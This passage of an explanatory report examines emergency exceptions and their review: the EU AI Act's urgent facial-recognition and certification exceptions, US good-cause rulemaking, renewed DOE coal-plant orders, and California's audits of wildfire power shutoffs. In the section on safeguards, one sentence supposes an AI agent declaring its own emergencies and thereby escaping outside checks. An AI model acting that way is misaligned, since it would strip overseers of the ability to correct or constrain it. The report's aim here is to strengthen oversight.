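The city could have sealed the barrels and taken samples. As long as the seals held, this would have kept people from eating the poultry as effectively as destroying it would, and the city could have returned the barrels if it turned out to be wrong. The Court was right that guarding food costs money, but it did not require the city to show that the cost was too high. Destroying the poultry would also have destroyed the best evidence of whether it was rotten, so the jury in a later lawsuit might have had to rely on the memories of the officials it was judging.

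Compensation can replace seized poultry, but it is a poorer remedy when people depend on what officials take. In the 1908 poultry case, the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that a right to sue later was ample protection, but in *Fuentes* it pointed out that no later hearing or payment can undo a wrongful seizure. *Sniadach v. Family Finance Corp.* (1969) concerned a Wisconsin law that let creditors freeze part of a worker's wages. The Court noted that a worker might eventually get the wages back but had to live without them in the meantime.

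The first loss can also cause others. Justice Brennan pointed out in his dissent in *Mathews* that after Eldridge's payments stopped, the family lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to creditors, and the parents and children had to sleep in one bed. The majority had reasoned partly that Eldridge would receive the missing payments if he won, but back pay would not have returned the house.

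Companies can suffer this kind of harm too. In *North Georgia Finishing v. Di-Chem* (1975), a creditor had frozen a company's bank account. The U.S. Supreme Court thought irreparable injury was likely enough to require some protection against an initial mistake.

These later cases were about debts and benefits, so the government could usually wait without doing serious harm. In an emergency, both acting and waiting can do irreparable harm. If the gas company wrongly closes a valve on a freezing night, an elderly tenant may die of cold, but if it wrongly leaves the valve open, the building may explode. A hearing afterwards would not help the victims in either case.

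Officials and companies can choose the least permanent action that removes the danger, such as sealing food instead of destroying it. They can also find out in advance who could suffer irreparable harm. A household with a ventilator needs a backup battery before the power goes out, so PG&E's list of customers with medical needs is more useful to it than any right to complain later.

### Live facial recognition in the EU

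The EU's AI Act allows police to act first in some urgent cases. It generally prohibits them from using live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people in a public place with those in a database almost instantly. The Act calls this "real-time remote biometric identification". Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban applies only if every part of the definition is met, so searching old recordings, for example, falls outside it.

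Police may use the technology for three purposes:

- to look for missing people, or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- to find people suspected of certain serious crimes

Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing it, and police normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority before each use. In an urgent case, they can start without permission if they request it without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

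The 24-hour procedure is still the law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans to the same article on AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of people without their consent. It did not change the 24-hour procedure, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

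The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 35* treats a case as urgent only if it is "effectively and objectively impossible" for police to get permission before starting, and police must explain why they could not ask earlier. This test also compares the time available with the time needed to get permission. If a country has a judge on call who can answer in ten minutes, police there should rarely be able to say that asking first was impossible.

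Suppose someone abducts a child near a railway station at 5 p.m. Police start scanning faces at 5:05 and ask for permission that evening. The next morning, the judge refuses because police scanned faces at every station in the city when two stations would have been enough. Deleting the data is a fairly good remedy for the thousands of passengers whose faces were scanned. It does much less for a man police stopped at 6 p.m. because he looked like the suspect. The Act gives him some protection by prohibiting decisions that harm him legally if they are based only on the system's output, but this may not cover the stop if the officers also relied on a witness's vague description.

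The Act sets a 24-hour limit for the request but no deadline for the judge's answer. The US mining law was stricter on this point, requiring the government to respond to an operator within five days. The Act's procedure also gives no role to the people whose faces the system scanned, most of whom will never know about it, so it resembles a search warrant issued late more than a hearing.

Deletion protects people's privacy, but it also removes evidence of how well the system worked, much as destroying the poultry would have removed the evidence of whether it was rotten. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring police to report every use to two national authorities, which report each year on the number and outcome of requests decided by judges and other authorities. If a large share of urgent requests were refused, that would suggest police were using the exception too freely.

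The Act also requires police to assess how the technology could affect people's fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database before they use it. In an urgent case they can register it later, but they must still complete the assessment first.

### Using an AI system before anyone has certified it

The AI Act has a broader emergency exception for high-risk AI systems. Before such a system goes into use, it normally has to pass a *conformity assessment*, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. According to Recital 130 of the Act, getting new technology quickly may sometimes be crucial for people's health and safety.

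Article 46 of the EU AI Act allows a national regulator to let a system into use before its assessment is finished, but only for exceptional reasons, such as protecting people's lives, the environment or key infrastructure. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must continue without undue delay.

When the need is even more urgent, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without the regulator's permission. They must then request permission during or after the use, without undue delay, but there is no 24-hour limit. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced.

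The regulator may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. The exception therefore postpones the full assessment but keeps the same standard. That standard could be hard to apply, because the regulator must decide quickly and without the assessment it would normally rely on. The regulator must also inform the European Commission and the other EU countries. If none objects within 15 days, the permission counts as justified under the Act. If one does, the Commission consults the regulator's country and the companies involved, and can have the permission withdrawn.

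The requirement to discard results works better for some systems than others. Suppose that during a flood, a civil protection agency uses an uncertified system to rank emergency calls. If the regulator refuses permission a week later, the agency can delete the rankings, but it cannot change which families the boats reached first. Deleting them would also make it harder for a family to show that the system had wrongly ranked its call near the bottom. An agency that expects to need such a system would do better to have it assessed before the flood season.

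Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not change it. But they postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, few requirements are in force for Article 46 to make exceptions to.

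## What keeps emergency exemptions from becoming routine?

Police in the EU who scan faces before asking a judge must explain why they could not ask earlier. If nobody checked these explanations, officials could start treating ordinary business as urgent, because acting first is quicker and avoids objections. US agencies have had an emergency exemption from the usual rulemaking process since 1946, and they use it often. The US Department of Energy has kept a coal plant open for well over a year through a series of 90-day emergency orders.

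### Making rules without asking first

Congress lets federal agencies make rules that bind whole industries, such as limits on truck engine emissions. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act sets out the procedure for making them. An agency must ask the public for comments and respond to them before it issues a final rule, according to The Regulatory Review's *GAO Calls on Agencies to Respond to All Comments*. It must also give reasons for the rule. Comment periods commonly last 30 to 60 days, and the whole process can take more than a year.

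An agency may skip public comment on a rule for "good cause", when seeking it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Comment is impracticable when delay would be dangerous, as with a newly discovered fault in an aircraft. It is unnecessary for trivial changes, such as correcting an address. It can be against the public interest when announcing the rule in advance would do harm. For example, if an agency proposed a price freeze and waited two months, sellers would raise their prices before the freeze began.

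The agency must publish its reasons for claiming good cause. It often issues the rule as an *interim final rule*, which takes effect immediately while the agency invites comments for a possible later version.

### How courts test the claim

The agency decides whether it has good cause, but people harmed by the rule can ask a court to overturn it. Judges usually consider first whether the emergency was real. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a rule that let the government ground pilots it considered a security threat. Officials had issued it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 without first taking public comment. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the same court rejected emergency rules for telephones that display captions for people with hearing loss. The Federal Communications Commission feared that the fund paying for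 the captions would run out, but it had not shown that this was about to happen.

Judges also ask whether the agency created the emergency by waiting. In 2017 the federal highway safety agency suspended a planned increase in fines for carmakers that miss fuel economy standards. It skipped public comment because the increase was about to take effect. But the agency had chosen that date itself, after several postponements, and a federal appeals court in New York ruled against it in 2018. If an agency's own delay could justify an exemption, any agency could avoid public comment by waiting until just before a deadline.

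Delay can be hard to tell from preparation. The pilot rule came 16 months after the attacks. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted an emergency rule requiring Covid-19 vaccination for staff at many health facilities, although officials had spent two months writing it. The majority thought that was reasonable for a 73-page rule that had to be ready for winter. Four justices dissented, and Justice Alito objected to putting a rule into force before asking for comments.

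A temporary rule is easier to defend, but being temporary isn't enough by itself. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit struck down an interim Environmental Protection Agency rule that let one manufacturer keep selling engines that exceeded a pollution limit, as long as it paid a penalty. The manufacturer had known about the limit for years, and the only emergency was its own financial trouble.

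### How often agencies skip the comments

In *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined rules published from 2003 through 2010. It found that agencies skipped the proposal stage for about 35 percent of 568 major rules (those with large economic effects) and about 44 percent of roughly 30,000 smaller ones.

Agencies in GAO's sample most often cited good cause as their reason for issuing rules without a proposal. They cited it for 77 percent of the major rules issued this way and 61 percent of the smaller ones, Compliance Week reported. Multiplying these percentages by the share of rules in each group that were issued without a proposal suggests that agencies used the exemption for about 27 percent of all rules.

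That is high for an exemption, but it doesn't show how often agencies abused the exemption. Many small rules are routine, such as address corrections, and don't need two months of discussion. The rate for major rules is more worrying because their effects are large enough for people to have something to say. The figures are also old, and GAO did not try to judge whether a court would have upheld each claim of good cause.

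GAO's more damaging finding was that agencies did not always respond to comments on major rules they had issued without a proposal. They had invited comments on 77 of the 123 such rules in the sample. BioWorld pointed out that these late comments are weak because the rule is already in force and the agency has no obligation to answer. Companies may also have spent money on complying by then, so even a persuasive comment can arrive too late to help them.

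A federal advisory body on administrative procedure had already recommended that agencies ask for public comments whenever they claim that taking comments beforehand is impracticable or against the public interest. GAO wanted the White House budget office to issue guidance encouraging agencies to respond to those comments. The budget office doubted the guidance would improve much, according to the Free State Foundation (2013).

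Public comments taken after a rule takes effect carry more legal weight if the agency then issues a final rule. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld final rules on religious exemptions from contraceptive coverage. The agencies had put interim versions into force before taking comments on them. The decision gives agencies a reason to invite comments eventually, but also makes it less risky to skip them at the start.

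### Repealing rules under the exemption

On 9 April 2025, President Trump told agencies to use the good cause exemption to repeal regulations they considered unlawful. Agencies were to give priority to rules that conflicted with ten recent Supreme Court decisions, according to a law firm's summary, *Trump Directs Agencies to Quickly Repeal Unlawful Regulations, Without Notice-and-Comment* (2025). Under the White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, each repeal needs only a "brief statement" of why the exemption applies. An agency that keeps a rule it had identified as suspect must explain why in a one-page summary.

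The White House argued that enforcing an unlawful rule is against the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when a repeal only brings regulations into line with Supreme Court rulings, according to JD Supra's *Rescission of Regulations Without Notice and Comment*. This is convincing if the Court has already struck down the rule, because no comment could save it. It is much less convincing if the Court ruled on something else and the agency must decide whether the same reasoning applies, because people who disagree with its interpretation could have something useful to say. It would also be hard to call the repeal urgent if the rule had been in force for years.

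Courts must consider each repeal separately, and the president's view of good cause does not bind them. They have kept examining emergency rules closely since April 2025. In November 2025, the D.C. Circuit suspended a Transportation Department rule that restricted commercial driving licences for many immigrants and had taken effect without prior comment. The judges thought the challengers were likely to win, partly because the department had not adequately explained how the rule would make roads safer. The decision is only indirect evidence of how courts will treat the president's argument, because this rule added restrictions instead of repealing them.

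### Ninety days at a time

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order a power plant to run during a war, or when the department determines that "an emergency exists" because of a shortage of electricity or a similar cause. An order that may conflict with environmental rules expires within 90 days, but the department can renew it.

The Department of Energy's *Learn more about Emergency Response* lists some orders that are easy to recognise as emergency measures, such as those from 30 June and 2 July 2026 to protect the grid in the Mid-Atlantic and the Carolinas during hot weather. It also lists orders that keep power plants open after their owners planned to close them. In *The President and the Power Grid*, Klass and Owen (2026) call the second group a sharp break with earlier administrations' electricity policy, because Congress wrote the power to issue such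 orders for wartime and sudden emergencies.

The first of these plants was J.H. Campbell, a 1,407-megawatt coal plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on 31 May 2025, but on 23 May the department ordered it to stay available. By spring 2026, the department had issued similar orders for six plants totaling about 4,300 megawatts and had let none of them lapse, according to Utility Dive. On 30 November 2026, it also ordered a coal unit at Florida's Stanton plant to stay available until the end of February.

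Campbell is now under its seventh 90-day order, which runs until 12 February 2027. By then, the orders will have kept it open for 630 days.

### Is there an emergency?

Energy Secretary Chris Wright argues that demand for electricity is rising and that closing working plants makes blackouts more likely. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), he said that keeping plants like Campbell available had prevented blackouts and "likely saved lives". The department also cites a report by federal regulators and grid officials on the cold weather of early 2026, which it believes showed the need for plants that can run in any weather. At a court hearing in May 2026, the government's lawyers argued that the department did not have to wait for a blackout before acting (Rives, 2026). The 2021 power shortage in Texas is a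 good reason to take that argument seriously, because operators had only minutes left by the time the shortage was obvious.

Some of the Department of Energy's evidence is weaker than it sounds. Its *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026) reports that the Stanton unit generated 66,230 megawatt-hours between 31 January and 6 February 2026, during a winter storm. That is an average of about 394 MW, so the unit was clearly useful. But its owner did not plan to shut it down until June 2026, so it would have been open during the storm anyway. The output also does not show that customers would have lost power without it.

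The challengers include Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups. They argued that the department may use section 202(c) only when an emergency is imminent, according to Inside Climate News. *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026), a critical article in The Regulatory Review, notes that NERC, which sets grid reliability standards, lowered its rating of the regional grid's risk from "elevated" to "normal" for summer 2026. NERC did so without counting on Campbell or the other plants under orders. The department now emphasises the danger in winter, which a normal summer doesn't rule out. But it has also said that the emergency is likely to continue for years, which would give the states time to plan for it.

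The two sides also disagree about cost. In May 2026 a lawyer for Consumers Energy put the net cost of the orders at $43 million. By November the company had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). The two figures are not directly comparable because the first is net and covers a shorter period. Environmental groups estimate the cost to customers at more than $600,000 a day.

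### What the court decided

On 11 September 2026, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Department of Energy in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. The panel held that section 202(c) applies only where the department identifies a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity, and the risk calls for immediate action by the department in particular.

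The second part matters because states normally decide which power plants to build or close. The judges noted that Congress had placed section 202(c) after two sections that let states and utilities coordinate their supplies or ask for federal help, and inferred from this sequence that the emergency power was close to a last resort. Consumers Energy had also spent several years planning Campbell's retirement, and both Michigan's regulator and MISO, the regional grid operator, had approved the plan after finding that the replacement sources would be reliable enough. The judges wrote that the department's interpretation "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

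The panel set aside only the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier. The department disagreed with the ruling and asked the full court to rehear the case, and two months later it issued the seventh order. An appeals court's decision normally does not formally take effect while a timely request for rehearing is pending, though *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026) describes the new order as defiance. A group of states led by West Virginia supports the department, arguing that the panel had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). In mid-November the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, which could end up at the Supreme Court. Other groups have brought separate challenges over plants in Pennsylvania and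 Florida.

### What each safeguard prevented

Campbell has stayed open despite the 90-day limit because the department that declares the emergency also decides whether it is over. An AI agent that could declare its own emergencies would have the same power. The expiry dates do help somewhat, because the department has to restate its case every three months and critics can see how that case has changed. But they also create work for opponents. Michigan's request that the department reconsider the fifth order runs to 94 pages, and the order lasted only until August.

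The 30-day limit on mine inspectors' orders was stronger, because the government had to hold a public hearing to keep an order in force. An emergency power could also require an outside body to approve any second order, or let the department renew an order only with evidence that was not available the first time.

Written reasons have worked mainly by giving judges something to test. The captioned telephone rules failed in court because the commission's explanation contained too little evidence. Reasons are less useful when they arrive late. On 8 September 2025, opponents of the second Campbell order asked the Department of Energy to reconsider it. The department's written answer, *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), is dated 21 January, about two months after the second order expired.

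Public comment after an agency issues a rule seems to have done the least to keep exemptions from becoming routine. Agencies can ignore the comments, and GAO found that they sometimes did. Comments can still improve a final rule if the agency intends to write one, so a deadline for the final rule would probably help more than another invitation to comment.

Among these safeguards, only court review clearly overturned emergency actions against an agency's wishes. The D.C. Circuit struck down the engine rule within about five months, which was quick enough to matter. At Campbell, the judges ruled almost 16 months after the first order, and the plant is still open. To control 90-day orders, a court has to rule within 90 days or suspend an order while it considers the case.

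### Does strict review make agencies too slow?

Officials who expect a lawsuit may spend weeks gathering evidence while the danger grows. They may also decide not to issue a rule at all, and then no case reaches court. The cases above include only agencies that went ahead, so they can't show how often strict review causes harmful delay.

Still, judges reviewed all of these actions after they had taken effect or been announced. The vaccination and pilot rules survived, so an agency with a real emergency can win. An agency also has less to fear from losing in court than a grid operator has from a personal lawsuit, because the court usually just cancels the rule. The department did not need a court's permission to respond to the hot weather in the summer of 2026.

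The department's better argument is that some mistakes are hard to reverse. Once a company dismantles a power plant and its staff leave, the company can't reopen it for the next cold spell, but a plant kept open unnecessarily can close later. That could justify a first order even on uncertain evidence. At the environmental groups' figure of $600,000 a day, 90 days costs about $54 million, which is little compared with the harm of a large blackout. But 90 days should be enough for the department, Michigan and MISO to check whether the region can do without the plant. If they find it can't, the state and the company can plan to keep or replace the plant. Seven orders cost $378 million at the same rate, and by the seventh the department has had 18 months to make its case through the ordinary process.

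## How should fast decisions be reviewed and audited afterwards?

Courts examine an emergency order only if someone sues. In California, power companies that cut off electricity to prevent wildfires must report on every shutoff, whether or not anyone complains. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates them, strengthened this system after the companies mishandled a series of shutoffs in autumn 2019.

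The 2019 shutoffs were planned, whereas PG&E's fast-trip settings cut power automatically. In a planned shutoff, company staff use forecasts of dry, windy weather to decide over hours or days whether to turn off lines as a precaution. The CPUC's guidelines ask companies to warn emergency services 48 to 72 hours ahead and other customers 24 to 48 hours ahead, whenever possible. The companies had far more time than is available to a grid operator or an automatic switch, yet they left reviewers very little evidence of their reasoning.

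### The shutoffs of autumn 2019

PG&E cut off power to about 729,000 customer accounts in 35 counties from 9 to 12 October 2019. It cut off about 177,000 customers later that month and about 941,000 between 26 October and 1 November, according to the CPUC's *Presiding Officer's Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2021). Many of them had no power for nearly a week.

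PG&E's notices told customers to check its website, but the website was down or not working for most of the first shutoff. The online maps were inaccurate, and emergency services could not always reach the portals where PG&E shared data with them. Over the three shutoffs, PG&E gave no advance warning to about 50,000 customers, or to about 1,100 customers registered as having medical needs. The missed customers were about 3 percent of the total, but someone who depends on a medical device needs time to find another source of power.

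In May 2021, a CPUC judge penalised PG&E $106 million for these failures. The judge subtracted $86 million in bill credits that the company had already given customers at the governor's demand. CPUC said shareholders would pay the remaining $20 million, mostly as further bill credits. The ruling could be appealed, but PG&E acknowledged that it "fell short of what our customers expect and deserve", CBS News (2021) reported.

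### Cutting power without weighing the harm

A separate investigation looked at how PG&E and the state's two other large power companies, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric, had decided to cut power. The commission ruled on 3 June 2021 that all three had focused on wildfire risk and had not properly weighed the harm of a shutoff. The rules required them to compare the two and to cut power only as a last resort.

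TURN, a consumer group, asked the power companies how they had determined that the benefits of a shutoff outweighed the risks. CPUC's *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2021) reports TURN's conclusion that PG&E and San Diego Gas & Electric had done no cost-benefit analysis and had no supporting documents. The commission thought the companies might have cut power more often than necessary, but without an analysis to examine, it could not tell which shutoffs were unnecessary.

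PG&E and Edison argued that they'd had only a few months to prepare, because the commission had adopted detailed guidelines in May 2019. The commission was unconvinced. In 2009 it had turned down San Diego Gas & Electric's plan for such shutoffs because the company had not shown that the benefits outweighed the harm. It had also described in detail how water pumps stop, traffic lights go dark, life-support equipment fails, and phone networks can start to fail after 4 to 12 hours as their batteries run out.

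The commission did not fine the companies for this failure, partly because they had been responding to dangerous and changing conditions. Instead, it ordered them to give up the revenue from electricity they don't sell during future shutoffs, until they show that they are weighing the harm better. Larger shutoffs therefore cost the companies more, but the amounts are small. The rule would have cost PG&E about $13.8 million in 2019, when it was in bankruptcy because of wildfire claims worth tens of billions. A company in that position still has a much stronger financial reason to prevent a fire than to avoid an unnecessary shutoff.

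### Reports and an observer inside the company

Companies must report to the CPUC within ten business days of restoring power. This rule existed before the 2019 shutoffs, but many of the reports were thin. PG&E admitted that only one of its 2019 reports described in detail the alternatives it had considered.

In June 2021, the commission ordered a standard template, annual progress reports, emergency training and a long list of corrections (CPUC, 2021). Each company now has to estimate the harm from a shutoff, explain how it weighed that harm, and state the threshold it used. A company officer verifies each report, and the public can comment on it. After a shutoff on 15 July 2026, for example, PG&E submitted its report on 30 July (PG&E, 2026).

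PG&E also has an outside observer, a role that began in May 2020, shortly before the company left bankruptcy. Filsinger Energy Partners, the consulting firm that monitors PG&E's safety for the CPUC, also fills this role for the governor's office. It attended hundreds of meetings and made 18 site visits between November 2024 and May 2025, according to the *Report to California Legislature Regarding Filsinger Energy Partners* (2025) from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. An observer can hear how managers discuss a risk before anyone knows the outcome, which is hard to reconstruct from a report written two weeks later.

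### Did the shutoffs improve?

PG&E's shutoffs have become much smaller. Of the five in the period the observer's report covers, the largest affected 21,357 customers and the others affected fewer than 600 each. After the December 2024 shutoff, PG&E restored power in 3.3 hours on average. One reason shutoffs are smaller is that PG&E now forecasts the weather in squares 0.7 kilometres across, down from 3 kilometres, so it can cut off smaller areas. Because the figures come from PG&E and a mild season also makes shutoffs smaller, they don't show how much of the improvement came from better decisions.

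Southern California Edison's record is worse, with 20 shutoffs in 2024, more than in any earlier year, while all the other companies together had 14. Two more shutoffs in January 2025 cut power to 515,589 customers. In CPUC's *SCE's Public Safety Power Shutoff Program* (2025), a letter to Edison's chief executive, the commission's president wrote that the programme had improved substantially since 2018 but that its performance over the previous 18 months raised serious concerns. She ordered the company's leaders to meet regulators every two weeks.

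In December 2025, the commission's staff penalised Edison $7.87 million for the January shutoffs. CPUC's *Citation Issued Pursuant to Resolution WSEB-1* (2025) lists 184,960 missed advance warnings and 85,064 missed notices after the power went off. It also describes a smaller version of the 2019 problem. Edison now calculates a ratio for each circuit to show whether the benefit of a shutoff outweighs the risk, but for five circuits that it cut off, it reported the ratio as "N/A" and did not explain how it had weighed the harm. The new reporting rules helped, at least in this case, because staff could see which circuits lacked an analysis.

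The penalties have often come too late to influence the next fire season. The table gives examples from CPUC (2026).

| Shutoffs in | Company | Penalty | Approved or paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | PG&E | $8,000,000 | October 2023 |
| 2021 | Edison | $2,339,690 | November 2024 |
| October 2023 | PG&E | $928,600 | October 2025 |
| January 2025 | Edison | $7,865,360 | January 2026 |

Since September 2023, staff have been able to issue penalties of up to $8 million themselves, which is probably why the last case took only a year. Even so, a company that wants to correct its thresholds before the next dry season has to learn from the ten-day report, because the penalty will come too late.

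### Judging a decision on what people knew

Reviewers who know how an emergency ended tend to think the ending was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People rated the ending they had been given as more likely than others did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is therefore a weak safeguard.

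Planned shutoffs are easy to misjudge in this way. After the largest of PG&E's five shutoffs, patrols found nine pieces of damaged equipment and two other hazards that could have started a fire if the power had been on, but they found none after the other four. These findings alone don't show that the largest shutoff was right and the others were wrong.

Suppose a company estimates that a fire has a 10 percent chance of starting and would do $100 million of harm, while shutting off the power would do $2 million. The company should cut the power, because the expected harm from the fire is $10 million. But nine times out of ten there would have been no fire, and customers will reasonably ask why they lost power.

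A reviewer looking at one such shutoff can judge only whether 10 percent was a sensible estimate given the forecast, but an auditor with a hundred of them can check the estimates against what patrols found. If the estimates are accurate, patrols should have found damage that would have caused a fire in about ten of the hundred cases. If they found it in only one, the company is overestimating the danger. If they found it in thirty, the company is underestimating it and has probably left other lines on when it should have shut them off.

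The California Public Utilities Commission asks whether a company acted sensibly given what it "knew or should have known" when it decided. Because of the words "should have known", a company can't excuse itself by not looking. The commission could fairly expect the companies to know in 2019 that a power shutoff stops water pumps, because it had told them ten years earlier. FirstEnergy's operators did not know in 2003 that their alarms had failed, but a reviewer could ask why repeated calls from a neighbouring company did not make them check.

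A reviewer can reduce hindsight bias by working in the same order as the person who made the decision. Someone else first assembles the forecasts, readings and messages that were available at the time, leaving out the outcome. The reviewer then writes down what they would have done and why, and only afterwards learns what happened. It helps to include cases that ended well, because otherwise the reviewer will guess that every case ended badly.

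### What an audit needs

The reviewer can work this way only if somebody made a record at the time. The record of a planned shutoff needs to include the forecast, the threshold, the alternatives and the names of the people who decided. For an automatic gas valve, it needs to include the sensor readings, the settings in force, the time of each step and any attempt to override it. In its 2021 decision, CPUC agreed with a small-business group that a report should show that the company really weighed the harm beforehand, rather than justify the decision afterwards.

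Auditors also need both the original and corrected versions of a record, since the original may be closer to what managers believed when they made the decision. PG&E's *2025 Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Season Report* (2026), for example, rightly corrected the number of local circuits that the company had considered cutting off in June 2025 from 47 to 67, and the number of affected transmission-level facilities from 22 to 9. Missing records can be worse than wrong ones. PG&E reported that it had met all its 2024 targets for clearing trees and other vegetation, but its internal auditors could not verify this from the records, and they had the same problem the year before.

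The number of shutoffs also depends on how a company counts them. Edison treated its activity on three dates in January 2021 as one continuous shutoff, according to CPUC's *Resolution SED-11* (2024). Combining shutoffs lowers their number without restoring anyone's power sooner. Counting the total hours customers spent without power would avoid this problem.

An audit also needs cases in which the system did not act, because a list of every time a gas valve closed includes all the wrong closures but none of the missed ones. California partly deals with this by requiring a report after each "high threat level event" as well as each shutoff, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The gas company could similarly examine readings that came close to the 20 percent limit without reaching it. It should also check, for every leak that residents or crews discovered, whether the valve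 should have closed. Reviewing quiet moments at random would be less useful, because nothing would have been wrong in nearly all of them.

A sample chosen to find problems can't directly show how common they are. For its latest safety report on PG&E, Filsinger Energy Partners inspected 400 structures awaiting repairs and deliberately included many with old repair requests. It referred 19 to PG&E, which raised the priority of five. All five requests dated from 2019 to 2021, so checking old requests was a good way to find hazards.

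Suppose a company has 1,000 old repair requests and 9,000 new ones, and an auditor checks 200 of each. The auditor finds problems with 26 of the old ones, or 13 percent, and none of the new ones. That is 6.5 percent of the whole sample, which is too high an estimate for all 10,000 requests because old ones make up half the sample but only a tenth of the total. The best estimate is 0.1 × 13 percent, or 1.3 percent.

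Auditors should reach their own conclusions rather than rely on the company's. San Diego Gas & Electric reported no failures to give advance notice of its power shutoff on 29 October 2023. Commission staff checked the times and found that the company had told emergency services on the evening of 26 October but had not told customers until the evening of 28 October, less than a day before the planned start (CPUC (2025)). Auditors can also be wrong, so the company needs a chance to respond. After Edison responded to 31 categories of alleged violations in the January 2025 shutoffs, the staff dropped two of them.

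Filsinger Energy Partners is less independent than the CPUC's staff. Its contract as safety monitor is with PG&E, although the commission approved the arrangement and helps choose what the firm examines. As observer, it visited sites monthly until PG&E asked for quarterly visits from 2025. Neither fact shows that the firm has been lenient, but a company under review shouldn't be able to decide how often the reviewer visits.

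Finally, someone has to be able to change the limit. An observer who writes reports can point out that a limit is wrong, but the company may leave it as it is. The gas company could decide in advance that a manager outside the operating team must reconsider the 20 percent limit within a month if more than a certain share of closings are wrong, or if the valve misses even one serious leak. That manager has to see both the wrong closings and the missed leaks. If she sees only complaints from households without heat, she will probably raise the limit, which may cause the valve to miss the next leak.

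Automatic decisions currently get less review than slow ones. California's power companies must report on each planned shutoff, but as of June 2026, only PG&E had to report separately on its automatic "fast-trip" outages.

### What 300 correct trips prove

Suppose automatic switches tripped 10,000 times last year. An auditor examines 300 of these trips, chosen at random, and finds no errors. There could still be errors among the other 9,700.

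If the true share of wrong trips is p, the chance that one randomly chosen trip is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that all 300 are correct is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect sample, the auditor sets this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The 95 percent upper bound is therefore about 1 percent. If more than 1 percent of trips were wrong, a sample of this size would have contained at least one wrong trip more than 95 percent of the time. Up to about 100 of the 10,000 trips could still be wrong. Dividing 3 by the sample size is a quick way to get the same bound.

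Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on the harm a wrong trip causes. It may be fine for a switch that leaves a street without power for an hour, but not for one that cuts off a hospital. To lower the bound to 0.1 percent, or 10 wrong trips, the auditor would have to check about 2,600 of the 10,000. Checking every trip that affected a hospital and a random sample of the rest would usually be less work.

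The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong trip. If she would notice only half of them, the bound doubles to about 2 percent, or 200 trips. Wrong trips can be hard to recognise on power lines, where PG&E could not find a cause for almost a third of its fast trips in 2025. The auditor should count those as unknown, because counting them as correct would make the sample look more accurate than it is. Even a large sample of trips cannot show how often the system failed to trip when it should have.

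### Penalties and confidential reports

Penalties give companies a reason to do things that a regulator can count, such as sending a notice on time, but also to dispute what counts as a failure. PG&E wrote in its post-season report that it had not sent some notices in 2025 because dangerous weather arrived faster than forecast, and that it did not consider these failures. It has a reasonable case, because the guidelines ask for notice "whenever possible". But a company penalized for each failure would have the same incentive to say this if its forecasters had been careless.

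A count of failures can also include sensible decisions. Edison withheld 13,242 power-restoration notices because fires had damaged the customers' homes. The commission's staff acknowledged this but still included those notices in the total.

Alongside its penalties, aviation has a confidential reporting system. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but their airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report such incidents to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. Trippe and Mauro used these reports in their study of automation surprises.

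NASA can't punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration can, but it normally does not fine a pilot or suspend a licence for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes, or pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years.

The arrangement encourages people to reveal what only they know. A pilot can admit that she thought the autopilot was in a different mode, a belief that the flight recorder may not reveal. She can also report a mistake that did no harm, so others can learn from it before the same mistake causes harm. A power company worried about penalties is unlikely to volunteer that an operator misread a screen and pressed the right button by luck.

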